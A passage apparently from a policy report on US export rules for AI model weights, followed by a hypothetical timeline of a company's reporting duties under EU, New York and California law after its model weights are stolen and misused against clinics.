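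In May 2025, just before the compliance date, the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and announced plans to repeal it. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the formal steps to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the announcement was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter article for investors, the formal repeal came in late 2026. The article seems to describe the same regulation as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which reports that the regulation took effect on 19 November and restored earlier licence requirements for chips. A full repeal would normally remove the control on weights too, but a company planning to send weights abroad should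 check the current regulations.

An export control on weights mainly restricts owners, since a thief is unlikely to apply for a licence. The control might have given prosecutors another charge against someone who sent stolen weights abroad. The November rule could hinder some thieves more directly. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, and such a company might need one of these data centres to run a stolen model for many customers.

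### A worked timeline

Suppose a company called Northmere sells access to a 1 TB model in California, New York and the EU. It used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model and has signed the European code. An intruder copies the checkpoint on 3 March 2027, and Northmere finds out three weeks later.

| Date | What happens | What Northmere has to report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The intruder uses a stolen storage key to copy the checkpoint, which takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second | Nothing yet, since it doesn't know |
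| 24 March | An engineer notices the download in old logs. Northmere saves the evidence, disconnects the affected machine and cancels the key | The European five-day period begins |
| 25–28 March | It replaces the other exposed credentials, fixes the flaw and rebuilds its servers. The stored checkpoint matches its recorded hash | Nothing to either state, because it knows of no injury |
| 29 March | It sends its first report to the AI Office | European deadline for the theft |
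| 5 April | It puts a retrained model and new filters into service | Nothing new |
| 19 April | The weights appear on a public site. Northmere finds its watermark in them and asks the site to remove them | It adds this to its next European update |
| 26 April | It is still investigating | European update due, four weeks after the first report |
| 12 May, 9 a.m. | Police tell Northmere that criminals used the copy to shut down a clinic's computers, that a patient died as a result, and that the group is about to attack other clinics | Both states' duties and a new European deadline begin |
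| 13 May, 9 a.m. | It has given the police what it knows about the copy | 24-hour deadline for imminent danger |
| 15 May, 9 a.m. | It reports to New York | 72-hour deadline |
| 22 May | It reports the death to the AI Office | European deadline of ten days for a death |
| 27 May | It reports to California | 15-day deadline |

If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the European deadline would have been two days, or 14 May.

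By the time Northmere discovered the theft, the thief could have been using the model for 21 days. At the earlier estimate of $960 per day, a rented server would have cost about $20,000 over that period and produced up to 1.8 billion tokens. Changing the live model on 5 April made the copy less useful against Northmere but didn't help the clinic. If the police hadn't traced the attack to the stolen model, Northmere would have had no reason to report the theft to either state.
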